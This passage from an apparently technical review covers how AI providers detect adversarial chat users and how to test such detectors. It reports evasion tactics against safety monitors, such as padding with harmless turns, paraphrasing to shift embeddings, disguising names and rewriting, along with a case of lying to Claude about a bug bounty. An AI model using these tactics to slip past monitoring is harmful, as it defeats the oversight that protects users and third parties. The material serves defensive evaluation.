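Removing CUSUM makes alarms earlier but less reliable. In the service with a million sessions and 1,000 attacks, the system without CUSUM would catch 51 more attacks and warn 0.38 turns sooner, but it would also raise about 59,000 more false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each additional attack caught. Even with the complete system, only about 1% of alarms would be correct, although the benign conversations in this test were harder than usual to distinguish from attacks because GPT-4o wrote them on the same topics.

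The simulation also measures how the assistant would respond to an attack, not whether this user is attacking. A harmless conversation could leave the assistant vulnerable, so an early alarm of this kind is a good reason to make the assistant more careful but not to punish the user.

### Responses in order of severity

Because alarms vary in reliability, Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with mild responses and becoming stricter if the risk persists. An operator can work through five steps:

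1. *Ask about intent.* The assistant asks what the user is trying to do, which costs an honest user a few seconds.
2. *Add friction.* The service asks for confirmation, requires the user to sign in again, limits the request rate, or restricts which documents the assistant can search.
3. *Use a stricter model.* The conversation moves to a more cautious model or gets stricter instructions. For an agent, the operator can pause access to tools.
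4. *Send the session to a person.* A trained reviewer reads the relevant turns and decides whether the user broke a rule.
5. *End the session or suspend the account.* The user loses access, possibly along with stored work.

A simple calculation shows why these steps need different levels of evidence. Let $H$ be the harm that a response prevents if the session is an attack, and $C$ the cost of the response to a harmless user. If $p$ is the probability of an attack, the response does more good than harm when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

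$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

The table uses invented costs and assumes that every response prevents 100 units of harm.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Minimum probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about intent | 1 | 1% |
| Add friction | 2 | 2% |
| Use a stricter model | 4 | 4% |
| Human review | 8 | 7% |
| Suspend the account | 1,000 | 91% |

With these costs, the alarm that is right 8% of the time justifies every response except suspension. Mild responses prevent less harm than the calculation assumes, so the alarm must be right more often than calculated to justify them. The right response also depends on the service. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a tutoring system should offer a student a hint or ask to see an attempt, because blocking the conversation would be an inappropriate way to stop them from copying homework.

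Stated intent is weak evidence because attackers can lie. Lee cites an attacker who broke into ten Mexican government bodies with the help of AI tools, after telling Claude that the work was for a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report security flaws). A stated purpose may still help a reviewer, who can check whether later requests fit it.

Human review can turn an unreliable alarm into a reasonable basis for suspension. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of true alarms and 2% of false ones. In the first example, they would confirm 855 of the 900 true alarms and 200 of the 9,990 false ones, so 81% of the confirmed cases would be attacks. If a second, independent reviewer must also agree, 812 true cases and 4 false ones remain. In practice, two people reading the same ambiguous transcript may make the same mistake, so the second review removes fewer errors than this calculation suggests.

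Reviewers need to know why the alarm went off. Mishra and colleagues propose a record that lists each signal's contribution to the score, when the signals began to change, any sensitive names the assistant disclosed, and the version of the policy in force. A program fills in the record from the stored measurements, so there is no risk of a language model generating a false reason. The record would also let a reviewer reconstruct the decision months later if the user appeals.

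Different attacks also need different reviewers. In Lee's design, the legal team handles distillation and data extraction, the trust and safety team handles jailbreaks and harmful use, and the security team handles stolen access keys. A mislabeled session may therefore reach people who can't interpret it.

An operator also has to decide when to clear an alert and lift restrictions. If the same threshold raises and clears an alert, a session near it may switch between two models every few turns. Mishra and colleagues recommend clearing an alert only after the risk has stayed low for some time. In Lee's simulation, rate limits and extra monitoring expire after a set period, so a wrongly flagged customer gradually regains normal service.

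Suspending accounts may achieve less than it seems to against an organised group. Lee's skilled simulated groups shift work from suspended accounts to the remaining ones, each of which can take on up to three times its usual amount. If the provider suspends half of a group's accounts, the others double their activity and the total stays the same. The total starts to fall only after the provider suspends more than two-thirds of the accounts, and at 70% the group gives up. These numbers are Lee's assumptions, but they illustrate why a provider needs to link accounts before it acts.

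### What providers say they do

Companies publish descriptions of these steps, though usually without error rates. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says that when it detects a ChatGPT user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. The reviewers can ban the account, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may contact the police. OpenAI also acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

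Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that check conversations in real time and can change how Claude responds. Anthropic also uses a model to summarise individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find misuse that is visible only across many conversations. Its staff can warn users or close their accounts.

According to its documentation, Microsoft monitors Azure OpenAI, which other companies use to build their own products, for harmful content and patterns of use, such as how often that content appears. Automated systems do most of the review, and authorised employees can read flagged material when necessary. Some customers can get approval to turn off human review and the storage of material for it. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending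 access.

OpenAI and Anthropic let people appeal a ban through an online form. Microsoft deals with the company that holds the Azure account, so a person using that company's chatbot has to complain to that company. Appeals are also of little use against mild responses. Someone whose conversation moves to a stricter model may notice only that the assistant has become less helpful, and may never learn that there was a decision to appeal.

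The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of false alarms, because many people who are wrongly banned will open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing. A provider would learn more by reviewing a random sample of all bans.

### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

False alarms fall most heavily on people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Suppose security researchers account for 0.5% of benign sessions, and a detector flags 60% of those sessions but only 0.7% of other benign sessions. The overall false-positive rate is about 1%, yet 30% of the false alarms fall on security researchers. Suspending these researchers can make the service less safe, because some of them find flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

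The consequences of missing an attack can range from a minor nuisance to serious harm to a third party. According to Lee, a missed distillation attack lets a competitor copy the model's abilities, while missed harmful use can lead to extortion or malware. A single threshold would be either too strict for the minor cases or too lax for the serious ones. It makes more sense to investigate possible help with a weapon on weaker evidence than possible bulk copying, but still require strong evidence before suspending anyone.

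Providers can reduce the burden on researchers by verifying their identity and purpose in advance. Alarms on a verified researcher's account could then go to a specialist instead of triggering an automatic suspension. But verification favours people at established institutions over independent researchers, and a verified account is more useful to anyone who steals its access key. Providers should therefore keep monitoring verified accounts but respond differently to their alarms.

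## Testing against new and adapting attacks

A detector's score depends on how closely the test data resemble its training data. The easiest test splits one collection at random, which puts the same templates, topics and authors in both the training and test sets. The hardest test uses an opponent who studies the detector's alarms and changes tactics. The table lists six kinds of test in rough order of difficulty.

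| Test | What is new to the detector | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | the individual sessions | It can recognise more of the same data |
| Unseen wording | the phrasing | It doesn't rely on exact phrases |
| Unseen dataset | the source, format and range of topics | It does more than recognise where a session came from |
| Human attackers | tactics that no template contains | Training on artificial attacks carries over to people |
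| Later attacks | methods invented after training | It ages slowly |
| Adaptive attackers | attempts designed to beat this detector | Evading it takes real effort |

Proper tests of unseen wording are less common than they appear. Mishra and colleagues retrained each detector on the paraphrased version of CRA-Bench, so it doesn't properly test unseen wording. A stricter test would keep the detector and its threshold fixed and paraphrase only the test sessions.

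### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much a detector's score is inflated when the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin gathered 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were simple classifiers trained on language model activations. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset supplies both training and test prompts, with *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, in which a detector is trained on all the datasets except one and tested on the remaining one, and this is repeated for each dataset.

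With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 on a new dataset, which means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The datasets' official test sets gave 0.997, so testing on held-out data from a familiar source doesn't reveal this drop. Across four language models, the AUROC was between 0.080 and 0.165 lower on new datasets than in cross-validation.

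Results on individual datasets varied widely around the average. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection it hadn't trained on, while one built on a small Qwen model caught none. An operator can't tell from the cross-validation score which of these results to expect.

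One reason for the drop is that 11 of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can infer the label by recognising the dataset. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop, because the gap was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both classes.

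Some of the drop may come from the choice of threshold rather than poor ranking. Fomin measured accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, although the best threshold varied widely between datasets. The AUROC of 0.912 was also computed from the pooled scores of many separately trained classifiers. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each ranks its own prompts well.

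Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including gradient reversal, and none closed the gap. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. No setting of gradient reversal both improved average accuracy and gave stable results across random starting points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset raised accuracy on one collection by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4, which suggests some of those directions also carry information about attacks.

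The study also tested detectors that companies already use. The table includes PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard, both from Meta, and Llama 3.1 8B instructed to judge each prompt. *Indirect injections* are prompt injections that arrive in outside material, such as an email.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
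| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's classifier, threshold 0.9 | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard catches nearly all plainly harmful requests but only about a quarter of indirect injections, so a single detection rate would be misleading. PromptGuard 2's lower detection rates are harder to compare because it flags far fewer harmless prompts than the others. However, Fomin reports that the activation classifier also leads on indirect injections at equal false-positive rates. The judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections across four versions of its instructions, and the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

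Indirect injections also complicate the detection of adversarial users, because the person in the conversation is usually the victim of an instruction that someone else hid in a document. In that case, a correct alarm is a reason to distrust the document rather than suspend the user's account.

All of these tests used single prompts. The closest equivalent for conversations is Kulkarni's experiment with SafeDialBench, where detection collapsed when that dataset was left out of training. A study of many multi-turn datasets, each with both attacks and ordinary chats, would show whether such a collapse is typical.

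### From synthetic attacks to human ones

Mishra and colleagues also ran other detectors on the test in which CRA-Net's alarm missed most human-written attacks. The test used the 750 attacks from CoSafe and the 222 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, all with three user turns. Their paper calls the attacks "human-authored" in some places and "human/red-team" in others, and doesn't explain who wrote each one. The table gives the results, including the share of ordinary chats each detector flagged at a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks.

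| Detector | AUROC | Chats flagged at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.063 | 98.7% |
| Topic drift alone | 0.616 | 64.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 | 100% |
| CRA-Net, length head | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| CRA-Net, length and family heads | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 | 100% (see below) |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had almost identical scores on the artificial benchmark, so an operator could not have predicted from those scores that only Llama Guard would do badly here. The confidence intervals for the two CRA-Net versions overlap, so we can't tell which version is better.

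The last figure for Qwen3Guard and its AUROC can't both be right. If catching 90% of attacks required flagging every chat, at least a tenth of the attacks would score no higher than the lowest-scoring chat. Those attacks could at best tie with the chats, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so it could not exceed $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$.

Drift alone ranks CoSafe attacks slightly above ShareGPT chats. This also casts doubt on Mishra and colleagues' claim elsewhere that drift causes the weighted sum to rank the chats above the attacks. Another signal must contribute to that inversion, and disclosure is a likely candidate because ordinary chats can contain many names and places.

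CRA-Net's ranking carried over to the new data, but its threshold did not, so the length-head model caught only 20.7% of the attacks. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score falls by half. But a fixed threshold would then miss any attack whose score had dropped below it.

| Test data | Attack scores | Harmless scores | AUROC | Attacks caught at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
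| Synthetic | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Human | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 of 3 |

Session length may explain part of the shift. CRA-Net was trained on eight-turn sessions with a loss that gave the last turns the most weight, so training put little weight on producing high scores by the third turn. Cutting the artificial sessions to three turns and choosing the threshold again would test this.

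A better threshold would have limited benefit. If one session in a thousand is an attack, about 1.1% of alarms would be correct at the original threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of attacks would reduce that to about 0.6%, because the detector would flag many more harmless chats. The 1.8% false-positive rate at the original threshold is also uncertain, since it is based on only four wrongly flagged chats and is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 4.5%.

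Researchers could recruit people to use one assistant through one interface, so that attacks and chats come from the same source. They would ask some people to break the assistant's rules and others to do demanding but legitimate work.

### Attack templates absent from training

Researchers can simulate new attacks by withholding known ones from a detector's training data. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, withheld every jailbreak rather than just one family, and trained their detector only on harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful requests. They then tested it on harmful requests disguised with three automated jailbreak methods: AutoDAN, Adaptive Attack and CodeChameleon.

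Alert reads activations from inside the language model. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers, $\mathbf{h}_c$ and $\mathbf{h}_g$, and multiplies them value by value:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_c \odot \mathbf{h}_g$$

Multiplying the two lists can erase a strong signal in one if the matching value in the other is close to zero. For example, 5 multiplied by 0.01 is 0.05. Lin and colleagues found that many values in the separate lists distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones and change little when someone disguises the harmful request. Alert therefore trains one classifier on each list and averages the two outputs. It also gives less weight to tokens whose activations are far from those of ordinary text, because jailbreak templates often contain meaningless filler.

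Average accuracy was 96.3% on Llama 3, 94.4% on Mistral and 90.0% on Vicuna. Using the two lists separately improved accuracy the most. In one test with AutoDAN, it raised accuracy from 49% to 93.8%, and Lin and colleagues then raised it to 97.6% by adding the token weights.

Older detectors often did no better than guessing. On one benchmark, GradSafe, the gradient detector that the Louisville team extended to conversations, was 94.7% accurate against AutoDAN but 49.5% accurate against Adaptive Attack. Testing only against AutoDAN would have made GradSafe seem to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks well.

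The test was not completely blind, however. Lin and colleagues chose which layer to use after looking at activations from AutoDAN jailbreaks, and they also used jailbreak prompts to compare the lists. Jailbreaks therefore influenced the design of the classifiers, even though none were in the training data. Strong results on the other two methods make this less worrying, but a test on attacks published after the design was final would be more convincing.

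Accuracy also doesn't show the false alarm rate. On XSTest, one of the three benchmarks, the scores for Llama 3 imply that Alert caught all 80 attacks made with Adaptive Attack but flagged six of the 78 harmless prompts, or about 8%. Because Alert looks for a harmful request inside a single prompt, it may miss one that a user spreads over ten polite messages.

### Tests in order of time

A time-ordered test trains a detector on past sessions and tests it on later ones, which is how an operator would use it. A random split lets the detector train on sessions newer than the ones it is tested on. If a collection covers ten months with equal numbers of sessions, about 90% of the training sessions will be newer than a test session from the first month. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this *temporal bias* and warns that it invalidates many published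 results on detecting attacks.

Testing a detector against new attacks requires a date for every session, which most security benchmarks don't have. The attacks and the harmless chats also have to cover the same period. If the attacks date from 2026 and the harmless chats from 2023, a detector can separate them using references to recent events or new software.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides dated jailbreaks and harmless prompts covering ten months. A detector trained on one month of human labels, then repeatedly retrained on its own predictions, performed as well as one that had human labels for the whole period. This is encouraging for operators who can't afford constant labelling.

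Research on other kinds of attack suggests that such gains may not last. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of internet addresses that malicious software generates automatically. Models trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years. Chat attacks may change faster or slower than these addresses, so an operator has to measure how quickly detectors get worse on its own service.

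### Retraining and its dangers

A detector that learns from its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a new kind of attack appears in 100 sessions in a month, and the detector flags 40 of them. It then adds those 40 to its training data as attacks and the other 60 as harmless. If the sessions are so similar that the retrained detector gives them all the same label, that label will probably be "harmless", and the detector will miss all such attacks next month. If it had flagged 60 at the start, the same process would have taught it to catch them all.

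Real classifiers change less abruptly than the one in the example, but they too can succeed on familiar attacks and fail on new ones. Training a detector on its own labels works best when it already recognises most cases of a new attack. A reviewer can keep the detector from learning to repeat its mistakes by labelling a random sample of unflagged sessions, provided those labels override the detector's own.

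Attackers can also exploit retraining by sending sessions that they expect the detector to mislabel. Keeping some human-labelled data out of every update and testing the detector on it would reveal the damage, because performance would fall.

*JailbreaksOverTime* adds a monitoring system for attacks that the detector misses. The system separates a jailbreak's reusable template from the harmful request inside it, then tests whether the template can also produce harmful answers to other requests. It doesn't need labelled examples because it identifies attacks by their effect. An attack that builds gradually over a conversation is harder to test this way because it may have no template to separate from the request.

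*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters that gets an update when its operators confirm a new problem. The process generates training examples from the evidence, validates them, filters them using the current model, and then trains the next version:

$$v_{n+1} = \text{Train}\big(v_n,\ \text{Filter}(\text{Validate}(\text{Gen}(E_n)))\big)$$

Here $v_n$ is the current guard model and $E_n$ is the evidence of the new problem. Starting from confirmed evidence avoids the worst danger of self-labelling, which is that the detector labels an attack as harmless and then trains on that label. But the generated examples may resemble each other more than they resemble real attacks.

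The researchers followed the model through six updates and tested it on six threats that appeared during that time: three new jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects that the model had not covered. They argue that fixed benchmarks can't reveal such gaps because they don't expand when new attacks appear. Their tests can show how well a guard model learns a threat that someone has already found. To measure how well it would recognise the next threat, researchers would need to test each version before updating it.

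An update can make a detector worse at catching older attacks or cause more false alarms. An operator should therefore rerun all earlier tests on every new version and keep the previous version available.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

None of the tests so far lets the attacker react. Fomin warns that a detector can do well on unfamiliar datasets and still fail against someone who designs an attack to evade it. In a 2025 study that Fomin cites, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

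Mishra and colleagues name three categories of evasion for conversations:

- inserting harmless turns between the adversarial ones;
- rewording messages so that their meaning stays the same but their embeddings move less;
- disguising the names of people or organisations in the assistant's replies.

The paper describes a plan to measure how much each change lowers the risk score and delays the alarm. It cites these evasion tests as support for its main claims but gives no results for any of the three. The changes are weaker than a real adaptive attack because a program applies them without checking whether they work. A real attacker can also influence the assistant's replies but can't edit them directly.

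Azarafrooz's benchmark for agents provides the best measurement of conversation detectors in the literature covered here. In that benchmark, rewriting got 80% of the attack sessions past the session judge. The coreset reader held up better, but the rewriting targeted only the session judge, so this result doesn't show how well the coreset reader would withstand an attack aimed at it.

Malware research shows why retraining on recent data is not enough. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained programs to disguise malware and tested them against detectors over three years. The table compares detectors retrained on selected new samples, detectors trained on disguised malware, and detectors trained on both. "Full knowledge" means the attacker had access to the detector's internals. The accuracy score is F1 averaged over the three years (higher is better).

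| Training | Accuracy score over time | Evasion, full knowledge | Evasion, limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| New samples | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Disguised malware | 29.5 | near zero | near zero |
| Both | between the two methods' strengths | 19.4% | 20.6% |

Retraining on new samples nearly doubled the accuracy score but barely reduced evasion, even though the attacking programs never changed after their original training. Training on disguised malware had the opposite effect. The percentages don't carry over to chat assistants, but it is probably also true there that a detector can keep up with ordinary changes in traffic and still be easy to evade. Each round of retraining should therefore include new attempts to evade the current detector.

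An attacker's chance of evading a detector depends on the number of attempts as well as the detection rate. If a detector catches 95% of attack sessions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of evading it at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure, so the chance could be higher. A provider can reduce this chance by closing accounts after repeated confirmed attacks, but only if it can link the attacker's next account to the old one.

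If every alarm triggers a visible block, an attacker learns exactly which messages failed. Delayed review reveals less but may let harmful replies through. Researchers should therefore test the detector together with the responses the operator plans to use.

### When the simulated attacker drifts off task

Human testers are expensive, so many studies use a language model as the attacker. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found that such attackers can fail in ways that make a defence look stronger than it is. Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B on single-message attacks and used it as the attacker. In preliminary 30-turn tests, it began to abandon its goal after about 15 turns. Between turns 20 and 30, it was thanking the other model for its insights and no longer asking for anything harmful.

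Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the attacker became polite because the other model's polite replies gradually filled the conversation. For the main experiment, he limited conversations to ten turns and told the attacker not to copy the other model's tone.

The experiment tested how well assistants resist attacks, but the same failure would distort tests of detectors. If 30 of 100 simulated attacks succeed with a detector in place, the detector appears to stop 70%. But if the attacker gave up in 40 of the sessions for reasons unrelated to the detector, only 60 were real attempts, and half of those succeeded.

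Drift can also lower a detector's measured performance. If researchers label a whole session adversarial, a detector that correctly ignores twenty turns of pleasantries may be marked as missing an attack. A detector trained on such sessions could learn another shortcut, which is to recognise the simulated attacker's strange politeness.

Models used as attackers sometimes refuse to write attacks. In Owiredu-Ashley's early tests, GPT-4 rejected about 85% of such requests. The specially trained attacker still refused three times in the main experiment, each time in a conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's five conversations lasted 41 turns in total, so the refusals removed about 7% of the attack turns, not the 30% implied by Owiredu-Ashley's count of three lost out of ten possible.

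The main experiment had just 15 conversations, one for each combination of five goals and three assistants. Four attacks succeeded, three on the first turn and one on the second. The assistants that resisted tended to refuse more firmly as the conversation continued. This could mean that persistence doesn't work well against these models, or that this attacker was bad at it. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the attacker was trained on single messages.

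### A test protocol

An operator or researcher can combine these tests in the following order:

1. *Freeze the detector.* Choose the model, threshold and responses before opening the test data. Anyone who changes them after seeing the results needs new test data.
2. *Separate the data by source and date.* Train on older sessions, set the threshold on a later period, and test on a period after that. Leave out whole datasets in turn, and make sure that attacks and harmless sessions come from the same sources and dates where possible.
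3. *Use a realistic share of attacks.* *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns against test sets whose mix of attacks and harmless cases matches no real service. If attacks are too rare to collect in natural proportions, measure the true-positive and false-positive rates separately and calculate precision for several plausible attack rates.
4. *Recruit human attackers.* Pay them for attacks that succeed, and let them work over several sessions. Recruit other people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security researchers and crime novelists.
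5. *Let the attackers adapt.* State what they know about the detector, what feedback they receive and how many attempts they get. Have someone check that each rewritten attack still seeks the original harmful result, since an attack that loses its purpose is not a successful evasion.
6. *Check simulated attackers.* Read a sample of their conversations, including the last turns, and count refusals and sessions in which the attacker abandoned its goal.
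7. *Repeat after every update.* Run the old tests again, collect new attacks, and give the adaptive attackers access to the new version.

The results should include AUROC, along with the true-positive and false-positive rates at the frozen threshold. Each rate should have a confidence interval and the number of sessions used to calculate it. If a detector catches 80 of 100 human-written attacks, the 95% interval is about 71% to 87%. The real uncertainty is larger if only five people wrote all 100 attacks.

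An evaluation should report averages along with separate results for each dataset, attack family, language and month. It should also report the share of attacks caught before the first harmful reply. For adaptive attacks, a graph of attack success against the number of attempts is more useful than a single success rate.

Researchers should run the same attacks with the detector switched off. Suppose 30% succeed without it and 20% succeed with it. Most attacks fail in both cases because the assistant refuses them, and the detector stops only a third of those that would otherwise succeed.
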